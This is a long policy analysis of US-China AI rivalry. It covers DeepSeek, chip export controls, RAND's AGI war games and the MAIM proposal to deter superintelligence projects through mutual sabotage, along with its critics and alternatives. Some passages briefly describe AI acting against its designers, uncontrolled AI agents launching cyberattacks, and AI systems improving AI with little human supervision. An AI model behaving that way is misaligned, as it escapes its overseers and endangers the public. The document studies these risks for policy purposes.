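AGI had meanwhile become a subject of military briefings. Before a public hearing in March 2025, lawmakers met privately with US Cyber Command, the Pentagon's AI office and DARPA, according to The Washington Times (2025). A RAND witness told the hearing that AGI might act against its designers' intentions. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* recommends that the government look for ways AI could lead to a "wonder weapon" and prepare for technological surprise.

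### DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that nearly matched OpenAI's best public model in mathematics and programming. DeepSeek had said that the final training run for the underlying model cost under $6 million, excluding earlier research. A week later Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day, because investors feared that AI companies would need fewer of its chips.

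Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry and said that a cheaper way of building AI, if real, would be good for the United States. He was responding to DeepSeek as a business competitor. Its R1 model gave China no new means of attack. Sputnik, to which R1 was often compared, had shown that the Soviet Union could build a rocket able to carry a warhead to America.

Members of Congress were more alarmed. In April 2025 the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security. It accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring its answers and copying American models. Several government agencies and states had already kept the app off official devices. These concerns were mainly about espionage and propaganda, and did not depend on a belief in superintelligence.

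Both sides of the argument over export controls cited DeepSeek as evidence. Opponents said the controls had failed, since a Chinese company had nearly matched the Americans with inferior chips. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had trained the model on about 2,000 of the modified Nvidia chips that China could buy until late 2023. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The supporters' argument is stronger, because one efficient model does not show what the company could have done with more computing power. But R1 showed that the controls could not keep China years behind.

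### Selling the H200

In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell China its H200, a chip far more powerful than those Nvidia had been allowed to sell there. The Commerce Department issued the rule permitting the sales in January 2026. Free Malaysia Today's *US gives green light to Nvidia H200 chip exports to China* (2026) lists the conditions: an independent laboratory must test the chips, China may receive at most half as many as American customers buy, and Chinese buyers may not use them for military purposes. The US government takes 25 per cent of the sales.

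David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, argued that chip sales to China would discourage Chinese firms such as Huawei from redoubling their efforts to catch up with Nvidia. On this view, the United States wins by keeping China dependent on American products. The rule allowing the sales still excluded military users and Nvidia's best chips, so the administration still saw AI as a weapon but gave that idea less weight than before.

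Critics kept to the older reasoning. Democratic senators objected that the chips could help China's armed forces, hackers and manufacturers, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. Deccan Chronicle's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Chip Exports To China With Some Conditions* quotes Saif Khan, a former Biden official, who estimated that the rule would allow about two million chips into China, as much computing power as a typical leading American AI company owned. It also reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million chips at about $27,000 each. Those orders would be worth about $54 billion, of which the US government would receive about $13.5 billion.

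A government that expected superintelligence to decide the contest would be unlikely to sell its rival that much computing power for a quarter of the price. The administration's sales policy is better evidence of what it believed at the start of 2026 than its adoption of the term "super intelligence" for its talks with Beijing that September.

China did not take full advantage of the offer. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress on 14 July that there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). American reluctance was not the only cause, since Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster, according to three unnamed people quoted in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

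Beijing was also holding back imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that Beijing approved the first deliveries in August, to ByteDance and Tencent. Most of each company's allowance, thought to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China. By then Chinese-made chips dominated China's market. Khan's two million chips had not arrived, but Sacks's hope that sales would keep China dependent looked doubtful too.

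### The controls in late 2026

Nvidia's newest chips remained off limits to China. On 17 November the Commerce Department said it would also restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power to train their models. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes four bills that would go further.

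| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to chip export rules |
| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers track where their advanced chips are |
| Match Act | Press allies to stop selling China chipmaking equipment |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department regulate Chinese firms' use of chips in foreign data centres |

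Senators had put the first three into their version of the annual defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the White House had advised on the bills but not endorsed them. Support for them grew after newspapers linked Nvidia's chief executive to a woman whom American officials suspected of spying for China, an accusation that Beijing called unfounded. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats had also just won both houses of Congress. Their leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, wanted the restrictions in the final bill.

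Congress was therefore more concerned than the president with denying China a weapon, although members of both parties also wanted to protect an American lead in business. Some of Trump's allies used harsher language than his sales policy would suggest. *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, describes the American lead as slight. It argues that China has kept up by stealing from American developers and sabotaging their work. If that is right, better security in American laboratories would slow China considerably, without any attack on Chinese ones.

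All these policies assume that the United States is ahead, so they are a poor guide to what officials would do if they learned that China had overtaken it.

### RAND's Day After exercises

RAND has been putting that question to players in a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". The format dates from the early 1990s, when RAND used "Day After" exercises to study the spread of nuclear weapons. Players act as the cabinet members and other senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. The players read about a crisis, discuss options their staffs have prepared and recommend a course of action. In a second turn, they receive new information.

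Girven, who works on the series at RAND, reported 52 runs of nine scenarios, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. Each session lasted two hours, which implies about 13 players at a time. The players included policymakers, researchers and people from industry. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 119 people took part in ten sessions of a later scenario about an AI-designed virus. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* says there have now been hundreds of runs.

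The Two Moonshots scenario closely resembles the situation the congressional commission feared. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of it. In the scenario, American intelligence reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, an American company announced that it had reached what it considered AGI and asked the government for help.

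Players first had to decide whether to believe either claim. They argued over what was holding American companies back, and often recommended more investment, looser energy regulation and access to government data, some of it classified. They also disagreed about how a Chinese AGI would endanger the United States. Many wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage. Robert Johnson's 1963 study had answered a similar question about the Chinese bomb, months after the Pentagon began planning to attack China's nuclear program.

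The players' beliefs about that advantage strongly affected their advice. Those who thought AGI would favour whoever developed it first wanted a more aggressive response, even if the government had to bypass its usual procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that might help American AI but make a crisis with China more dangerous. Players who worried more about falling behind than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China.

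This is good evidence that the two readings of AI lead people to different policies, because all the players had the same scenario. It is weaker evidence about which reading a real cabinet would choose. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, writes that a government whose rival seemed close to superintelligence might fear that the rival would subjugate it or that the technology would endanger everyone. In Two Moonshots, these fears led players toward opposite policies.

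### A Chinese lead in cyber power

In RAND's Cyber Surprise scenario, published in 2026, players acting as senior American officials faced a Chinese lead in cyber power that came from AI. By one summary, they leaned towards an aggressive response, including acquiring the Chinese model or disrupting it.

Acquiring a model and disrupting it are very different aims. A country that steals a copy is catching up, as the Soviet Union did with IBM's computers, and it leaves the original intact. Disruption is sabotage, and it works only if the attackers reach every important copy, including backups. It could also be a preventive attack, if it is meant to stop China's advantage from growing, or an act of defence, if China is already using the model against American networks.

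The two operations may look the same from Beijing at first. Spies with enough network access to copy a model can often damage it as well. If Chinese engineers found the intruders, they would have to guess whether the goal was theft or sabotage, and they might assume sabotage.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of another RAND scenario, Robot Insurgency, in which AI agents carried out a global cyberattack. Players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI that nobody controlled. A government that wrongly blamed China might attack the one state whose help it needed.

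### Other war games

Officials have also practised defending against Chinese AI during a war. In May 2026 the US Army and executives from 14 technology companies played through a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The adversary's AI launched repeated cyberattacks and adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than people could respond. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, asked afterwards whether commanders should accept less human control over their own AI in wartime than in peacetime. The exercise treated the rival's AI as a fast weapon in an ordinary war, much as Soviet officers had treated American computers.

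In July, members of the House of Representatives played the United States against an AI agent playing China, in a game run by the think tank CSIS. In the scenario, China was moving against Taiwan and wanted to delay American forces. CSIS's *Red Kraken* explains that each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, and needed three more tokens than its opponent to win a target. Five targets were ordinary infrastructure, such as ports and railways, and five were AI systems. The House members spread their defences, while the AI concentrated on West Coast ports.

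The rules favoured concentrating tokens on some of the targets. Each side had 30 tokens, so if a defender put three on each of the ten targets, an attacker who moved second could put six on each of five and win all five. The result is therefore weak evidence of how clever the AI was. Defense One (2026) adds that the players had to consider whether moving American forces would deter China or escalate the crisis. Reporters had to leave the room so that lawmakers could speak freely.

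The Republic of Agora (2025) describes an earlier set of games in which researchers asked players what they would count as war. In one, a cyberattack on a Chicago water plant killed people while China appeared to be preparing to invade Taiwan, but intelligence agencies had low confidence about who was responsible. In another, Iran breached the Hoover Dam and killed thousands. Players gave mixed answers about whether the United States was at war, and they generally wanted to punish the attacker without escalating.

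If Americans hesitate to call even such attacks war, they may expect China to tolerate a non-lethal operation against a data centre. Chinese leaders might not tolerate it if they thought the data centre was vital to their country's survival.

Players in these games never had to decide whether to stop a rival's AI project in peacetime. RAND's Breakwater, a game about preventive cyberattack between the United States and China, is aimed more directly at that decision. In Root's model of the race to AGI, states that play only once end up sabotaging each other. Adding either wonder weapons or the option to strike first made the rivalry less stable. But the players in his model are equations, and he chose their payoffs, so his results show what follows from those payoffs and not whether officials have them.

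### From the game room to the White House

The strongest reason to be careful with these exercises is that the scenario tells players the threat is real. In the first section's example of a limited strike, attacking meant a loss of 0.1, and success was worth 0.36 if the rival's rise was otherwise certain. A player who accepts a briefing that China is pulling ahead would therefore need only a 28 per cent chance of success to justify sabotage. An official who thought the same briefing had a 25 per cent chance of being right would reject even a strike that was sure to work, because its expected benefit would be 0.09, less than the loss from attacking. Real leaders would spend much of a crisis arguing about how likely the threat was, as Kennedy's and Johnson's officials did over China.

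They would also have more time. In October 1962 Kennedy and his advisers at first leaned towards an air strike on Cuba, and took days to settle on a blockade. A two-hour session may record something like a first reaction. But if an AI crisis moved as fast as some researchers expect, a government might only have time for a first reaction.

Players in war games are not always reckless, even though they lose nothing if their advice is bad. Reid Pauly's 2018 study of American war games from the Cold War found that experienced players were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. Players may be cautious because colleagues are watching, or because they bring their real beliefs with them.

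The samples are also small. People in the same room influence each other, so a session with 13 players is closer to one observation than to 13. Even if all six groups in a scenario had recommended sabotage, that would be statistically compatible with only about 54 per cent of similar groups doing so. Girven describes the goal of the series as preparedness, and RAND does not present it as a forecast. Finding gaps in a government's plans does not require a large sample.

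Even war games played by real decision-makers may not predict what those people later do. In September 1964 McGeorge Bundy, Curtis LeMay and other senior officials took part in SIGMA II, a Pentagon war game about Vietnam. The game suggested that bombing the North would not stop the war in the South. The United States began sustained bombing six months later.

Surveys can reach far more people than games, and researchers can test the effect of changing one detail at a time. The best-known experiments on preventive attack concern nuclear weapons. For a 2013 article, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks asked Britons and Americans whether they would support striking a country that was about to build its first bomb. Support was more than ten percentage points lower in both samples when the country was described as a democracy. This suggests Americans would be readier to strike a Chinese project than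 an allied one, but the country in the survey could not yet retaliate with a nuclear weapon, while China already has hundreds of them.

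## The proposal to deter AI projects by threatening sabotage

Some players in RAND's exercises wanted to disrupt a Chinese AI model during an invented crisis. In March 2025 three Americans had proposed that AI powers keep the peace by permanently threatening each other with such sabotage. They were Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which either side could destroy the other even after being attacked.

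### A prediction and a recommendation

The premise of MAIM is that no great power would accept a rival's monopoly on superintelligence. A rival could use such a system to dominate everyone else, and losing control of it might endanger everyone, including the rival. In either case other states would fear for their survival, so Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to act before the project succeeds.

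These states would start with espionage, to learn how far the project had got. They might then secretly sabotage a model's training, and later launch open cyberattacks. If the project still continued, they might bomb data centres or threaten targets unrelated to AI. Each side can foresee this, so in theory neither will try for a monopoly.

Hendrycks later answered his critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), written with Adam Khoja, a researcher at the same centre. They argue that AI projects are currently easy to sabotage. The largest data centres hold billions of dollars' worth of hardware and give off so much heat that they would be hard to put underground. AI companies protect their secrets badly, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

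Besides predicting how states will behave, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that governments preserve this mutual vulnerability and make it safer. To do this, they say, governments should tell each other which projects they would not tolerate and how their responses would escalate. They should also build data centres far from cities, develop ways to inspect them, and avoid fortifying them in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance. A reader could accept the prediction but still think it dangerous to follow the recommendation.

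The 2025 paper presents MAIM as a description of the position AI powers are already in. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, the same three writers made a weaker claim, that they expected it to "become the default regime" as nations recognised the possibility. The evidence favours the weaker claim. The United States and China can probably each disrupt some of the other's AI projects, but neither is known to have threatened to do so over superintelligence. David Abecassis makes a similar point in *Refining MAIM*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that people could lose control of AI. He asks why, apart from export controls, nobody yet sees threats or sabotage meant to stop AI progress.

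Oscar Delaney of IAPS has estimated how likely the prediction is to come true. He thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China will expect an American monopoly on superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If it does, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens too, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent.

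Delaney describes the 25 per cent as the chance that MAIM slows AI by at least six months. By his definitions, the chance of attacks causing that delay is 42 per cent, because the last step concerns only whether Washington then gives in. His calculation also leaves out the outcome that supporters of MAIM most want, in which the threat alone restrains the United States and China never attacks. The total is also sensitive to small changes in the three estimates. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39 per cent, and lowering each by ten would give 15 per cent.

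### What a rival could see

A government can't stop a dangerous project that it doesn't know about. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that MAIM relies too heavily on watching chips, data centres and computing power. Progress also comes from new algorithms, model designs and ways of using data, which are much harder to see. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, although American intelligence had been following Chinese AI for years.

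Arnold describes two possible mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, when it was only preparing a national cloud-computing service. Or they might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until China had an unbeatable lead. He thinks a frightened government would worry more about the second mistake and so be inclined to attack on thin evidence.

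The first mistake would be common even with good spies. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance in any year that a rival is running a project dangerous enough to attack. Suppose also that spies would notice such a project nine times in ten, but would raise a false alarm in one in ten of the years without one. About two in three alarms would then be false. If the spies cut false alarms to one in fifty of those years, about three in ten alarms would still be false. A government that attacked at every alarm would sometimes start a conflict when there was no dangerous project.

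Arnold thinks American AI companies are easier to spy on than Chinese ones, though many Chinese firms publish their models. Delaney argues that because many influential people in China doubt that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, Beijing might know exactly what an American company was building and still misjudge what the system would do.

Espionage can also cause alarm, because agents sent to find out how advanced a model is may be able to steal it as well. Arnold adds that a state afraid of sabotage would have reason to spread false information that made its AI look weaker than it was.

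Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think MAIM would help because states threatened with sabotage would have a reason to accept inspections and let others verify where their chips are. MIRI's Abecassis finds this circular, because to demand inspections a state must threaten to attack when its rival crosses some line, but without inspections it can't tell when that happens. It would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres, and governments generally resist that kind of blackmail.

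Hendrycks and Khoja are right that MAIM did not create the problem, but MAIM could make it worse. A state that knows visible projects invite attack has a reason to hide them, as Iraq did with its nuclear plants after the Osirak raid. Inspections would therefore have to come before serious threats of sabotage, but MAIM's supporters expect the threats to lead to inspections.

### Where the line would be

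Nuclear deterrence depends on an event that nobody could mistake for anything else. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, IAPS researchers Wildeford and Delaney ask what the AI equivalent would be. If the United States approaches superintelligence step by step, no single step may seem worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which a large fleet of AI systems designs the next generation of AI without human help, as opposed to people using AI tools in their research. They consider it the most plausible route to a decisive lead and also a likely way to lose control, because people would barely supervise the work.

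But companies could approach full automation gradually. If the share of research done without people rose by five percentage points a month, the change would take twenty months. A rival that waited for 100 per cent would be acting very late, but if it acted at 60 per cent, it would have to explain why 55 had been acceptable. Abecassis adds that developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and that they often improve a model considerably after its main training. A foreign government would know even less about what a model could become capable of.

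He also worries that if a recursion led to superintelligence within days or weeks, nobody could detect it and respond in time. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that, under most projections, it would take months or years. They suggest that if those projections are wrong, states could use their improved knowledge of each other's projects to agree on earlier lines.

They also deny that deterrence needs precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney notes that Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down a Russian aircraft, but is still cautious.

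These examples support MAIM less than they seem to. An attack on a power grid is clearly hostile, and the only doubt is how severe the reply would be. Training a larger model is normal business, so a rival would have to guess whether the other side regarded it as hostile. Drawing clear public lines also has dangers. Kennedy's warning about missiles in Cuba, for example, later made it hard for him to do nothing.

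Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the factories that make advanced chips or at data centres that hold large numbers of them. Inspectors and satellites can monitor these far more easily than research methods. But the world would lose many ordinary benefits of AI, and states would have to threaten force when their leaders were least convinced of any danger.

### Whether sabotage would do more than delay

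Abecassis doubts that sabotage could stop a determined country. Developers monitor a model's training closely and save copies along the way, so they would probably notice interference and return to an earlier version. Even Stuxnet broke only some of Iran's centrifuges, and the computers used for AI vary in type, owner and location. An attack that spread slowly through them would give their operators time to switch machines off.

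Abecassis has also watched teams representing the United States and China play two tabletop exercises, Superintelligence Rising and AI 2027. The teams often sabotaged each other in secret. Both kept developing AI, but more slowly. He admits that the sample is small, but he has not yet seen a game in which sabotage, cyberwar or even air strikes halted AI development.

A delay could still matter, because Hendrycks and colleagues are concerned with the gap between rivals rather than how far either has got. If one country is six months ahead and an attack delays it by six months, the other catches up. But if both sides use sabotage and delay each other equally, the gap stays the same. The attacker must also be able to repeat the delay, and the victim learns from each attack which weaknesses to repair.

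The RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr object that even a credible threat of sabotage may not deter anyone. At worst, sabotage would cause a state to lose its project, but the state would also lose it by giving it up, so it might as well continue. The payoffs that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use in *Against racing to AGI* to set out the case for racing can show when this is true.

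Suppose two states each get a payoff of 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0, so without sabotage each does better by racing, whatever the other does. If sabotage stops a lone racer with probability s, and a stopped racer gets only 1 because it has wasted money and made an enemy, racing alone is worth 4 − 3s on average. This is less than the 3 from holding back once s is above one third. If a stopped racer instead gets 3, the same as if both states had held back, racing alone is worth 4 − s. This is never below 3, so even a certain threat of sabotage cannot deter a state from racing.

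Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr in effect assume the second case. The first seems closer to the truth, since a failed project costs a lot and an attack may lead to a wider conflict. In that case, though, the threat works only if each state expects the other to hold back. A state that is sure its rival will race gets 2 by racing too and 0 by holding back, unless its own sabotage is effective enough to protect it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who oppose racing, think carefully designed deterrence might help but put more weight on cooperation. They also warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, so one third is an illustration and not an estimate.

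Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM might not prevent superintelligence, but say it would still make a state racing to build it spend money on protection and steer that state towards less alarming methods. They add that if the state fortified its data centres and refused to negotiate, its rivals would know that it meant to dominate them. But the rivals could be wrong, because a state might fortify its data centres for fear of thieves or terrorists, or because its rivals had announced that they might attack.

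### Whether the victim would retaliate

Wildeford and Delaney point out that the threat of retaliation might deter the sabotage itself. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on a data centre in the United States would be even more dangerous, and China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could strengthen this fear by promising massive retaliation, hardening its data centres and hiding its progress. Wildeford and Delaney call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear rules.

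According to Hendrycks and Khoja, this objection treats MAIM too much like MAD. MAD deters an attack by promising to punish it afterwards. Under MAIM, a state stops a project before it succeeds, so it doesn't need to survive a first strike or prove who was responsible. They compare MAIM with American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They also say that pursuing superintelligence to dominate others could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. Most governments don't think this way, but MAD would also have sounded absurd in 1930.

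Iran is a poor precedent for sabotaging a nuclear-armed rival's AI projects because it had no nuclear weapons. Even so, the bombing of June 2025 did not settle the dispute over its nuclear programme. The legal case for bombing a data centre is also weak, at least for now, because the attacking state would have to persuade others that the danger was immediate.

Starting with mild measures and escalating gradually is the best answer to the risk of retaliation. Governments already tolerate much cyber espionage and some cyberattacks, so the milder measures might not start a war, and they would warn the victim that worse could follow. But the measures that a nuclear-armed victim might tolerate do the least lasting damage. In Mazarr's view, neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. MAIM is therefore much more believable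 as a forecast that hacking and spying will slow both sides than as a threat by one nuclear power to destroy another's AI industry.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues also fear the policy's effects in a crisis. If neither side knew when the other would reach the dangerous point, each would watch the other with near paranoia. They call the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that a race without agreed rules would be worse. They may well be right, but neither side has shown that the policy and such a race are the only choices.

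### Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres

Data centres have already been attacked in war. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged when a drone came down nearby, according to Amazon's statement in Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, considered this the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

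The data centre strikes were part of a larger barrage against several Gulf states, which Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* describes as Iran's response to the attacks that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had deliberately targeted the Bahrain site because it did work for the American military, according to *Iranian Drone Strikes Disrupt AWS Data Centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026). That explanation covers only one of the three sites, and if Iran had missed its main targets, it would have had a motive to claim that the damage was intentional.

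The claim was at least plausible. The American military uses AWS to run an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*. The Pentagon did not say whether the strikes had affected its work. They knocked out civilian banking, payments, food delivery and taxi apps, and some services were still not working properly ten days later.

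The strikes support one part of the case for MAIM, that data centres are large, fixed and hard to defend. As Kahn (2026) puts it in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, the cloud has an address. Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that one can take over if another fails, but the strikes disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once. Spreading computers over several nearby buildings offers little protection against an enemy who can hit more than one.

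Otherwise the episode is a weak test of MAIM. Iran was already at war, and its stated reason was the Bahrain site's support for American forces at the time. It did not claim to be stopping the development of a future model. Soviet officers had planned the same kind of wartime attack on NATO's command networks. Iran also hit buildings in small neighbouring countries, and the United States was already bombing it, so it had little more to lose. A peacetime attack by China on a data centre in Texas would be a very different decision.

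The strikes may have changed expectations, though. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in 2025 that governments regarded missile attacks on data centres as "beyond the pale". A state has now carried out such an attack and given a military reason for it. As armed forces rely more on commercial AI, attackers will find it easier to present data centres as ordinary military targets, whatever they think about superintelligence.

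### Why promises lose their value

The leading state could try to reassure its rivals instead of threatening them. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss this quickly, saying that an American assurance would not comfort Russia. Patell and Guest think the idea deserves more attention. They ask how the United States could persuade its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival, even if its AI made it easy to do so.

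Patell and Guest begin with two reasons for doubt. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is a severe form of the commitment problem. A country's present behaviour is a poor guide to what it would do once it had a decisive strategic advantage. The second, the type shift problem, is that intentions change. Voters replace governments, and leaders who never wanted to dominate anyone may become tempted once they can. Gorbachev had reason for both doubts when Reagan offered to share his missile shield.

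Political scientists distinguish four ways a state can make a promise more believable by accepting some loss to itself. Patell and Guest examine how each would work for a state on its way to a decisive advantage.

| Method | When the state pays | Example | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, only if it breaks its word | A public pledge to respect other states' sovereignty | Loss of reputation may not matter to a dominant state |
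| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Mobilising troops in a crisis | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Maintaining a base abroad | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping its word | Leaving valuable assets in escrow | The deposit may be too small |

Sunk costs are a poor signal of peaceful intent, as a simple example shows. Suppose that avoiding a preventive attack is worth 10 to a state that has no wish to dominate anyone. An aggressive state gains the same 10 and expects another 30 from dominating its rivals later. It will accept any sunk cost that the peaceful state would accept, so the rival cannot use that cost to tell which kind of state it faces.

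Escrow is more promising because it costs an aggressive state its deposit, while a peaceful one gets its deposit back. In this example the deposit would have to be worth more than 30 and keep its value. If AI made the state ten times richer, it might willingly give up a sum that looks enormous now in order to dominate others. Whoever held the deposit would also have to be able to refuse to return it to the most powerful state in the world.

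### What the United States could do now

Patell and Guest accept that no single measure would be enough and suggest combining several. Regular talks would let American officials repeat their assurances as governments changed and find out whether rivals believed them. Officials could stress uses of AI that would also benefit rivals, such as curing diseases. Patell and Guest admit that talking is easy, but it could prepare the way for commitments that are harder to make.

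Developers could also write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. An American model would then refuse to help overthrow a foreign government. The most ambitious version would be what Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes aggression impossible instead of only discouraging it.

At present nobody can give such a guarantee. Developers can't make a model refuse every forbidden request, and anyone who holds a copy can cheaply retrain it to drop its refusals. China would have to check the models it knew about and confirm that no secret ones existed, which might mean tracking much of the computing power in the United States. A model that refused to plan an attack might still invent materials or sensors that made one easier. It might also help build a successor without the same restrictions.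 Limits built into the chips could help, but may take several years to develop.

These obstacles matter most if the rival is certain of the worst. Patell and Guest think real adversaries would have doubts, and that reassurance needs only to make those doubts large enough to prevent an attack. Suppose Chinese leaders put the chance that AI could give a decisive advantage at 80 per cent, the chance that the United States would get one at 70 per cent, and the chance that it would then use that advantage to endanger China's survival at 60 per cent. Multiplied together, these give about 34 per cent. In the earlier example of leaders who greatly feared subjection by a nuclear-armed rival, an attack became worthwhile above about 26 per cent. If American assurances lowered only the last figure, to 40 per cent, the combined chance would fall to about 22 per cent, and the leaders would wait.

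The figures are invented, but they show that a promise can be useful without being fully believed. They also show that it would achieve little with a government already convinced that the United States is hostile, as many Chinese officials appear to be. With such a government, the United States would do better to influence the other two figures, which it could do by not boasting about superintelligence or by giving up part of its lead. A rival that expects to catch up within a few years also needs to trust the United States only until then.

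### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr proposes a policy he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, whereas MAIM relies on threatening such attacks. Each would watch the other's progress closely and invest enough to avoid falling far behind. Above all, they would harden and disperse their data centres, strengthen cybersecurity and prepare society for accidents and terrorist attacks involving AI.

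His case rests on the forecast that superintelligence will come through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with years between a discovery and its practical use. No country would then suddenly be able to dominate the rest. He concedes that perceptions matter as much as reality, but he thinks the slow and uneven progress will be obvious enough to calm leaders on all sides.

That last step is doubtful. Leaders can fear a sudden change while a slow one is happening, as they did in the years of the missile gap, especially if the rival's companies keep announcing that superintelligence is near. Mazarr's forecast may be right and still fail to reassure the people who would order an attack. His promises of restraint would probably matter most in the case he considers unlikely, in which one side believes it is running out of time.

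Mazarr and the supporters of MAIM also disagree about hardening data centres against attack. Mazarr argues that MAD kept the peace because both sides could protect their means of retaliation, so AI powers should protect their data centres too. But a missile in a silo mainly protects its owner against attack, whereas a bunker would protect a superintelligence project while it developed something that might disarm everyone else. Dispersing and fortifying data centres would frighten a rival that feared a decisive advantage and might provoke an early attack, though a rival that saw AI as just more computing would hardly notice. Some hardening is still sensible against criminals and terrorists, and a government could explain it to its rivals before starting to build.

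Mueller has since developed a related strategy with David Frelinger, also of RAND. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to concentrate on surviving the arrival of AGI, whichever country develops it first, rather than on winning or slowing the race. They propose making the US AI industry harder to disrupt and preparing defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy borrows from the measures that kept the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War stable.

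AGI Rideout depends less than the other proposals on guessing what a rival thinks. MAIM requires the rival to believe that superintelligence would be decisive, and that others can see its project and would attack it. Patell and Guest's proposal requires the rival to have some doubt about American intentions, and Mazarr's requires it to recognise gradual change. Frelinger and Mueller's defences would be useful whether or not a rival believed any of these things. They would also make domination harder, which might persuade a rival that being first is not worth such a great risk.

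But a stronger American defence does not by itself reduce China's fear of American AI. China would have to take similar measures, above all to protect its nuclear forces, and Fearon's argument suggests that a large nuclear power could do this if it had enough time. Americans have usually treated improvements to China's nuclear forces as a threat. If the United States wanted China to feel safe beside a more advanced American AI industry, it would have reason to tolerate some of these improvements.
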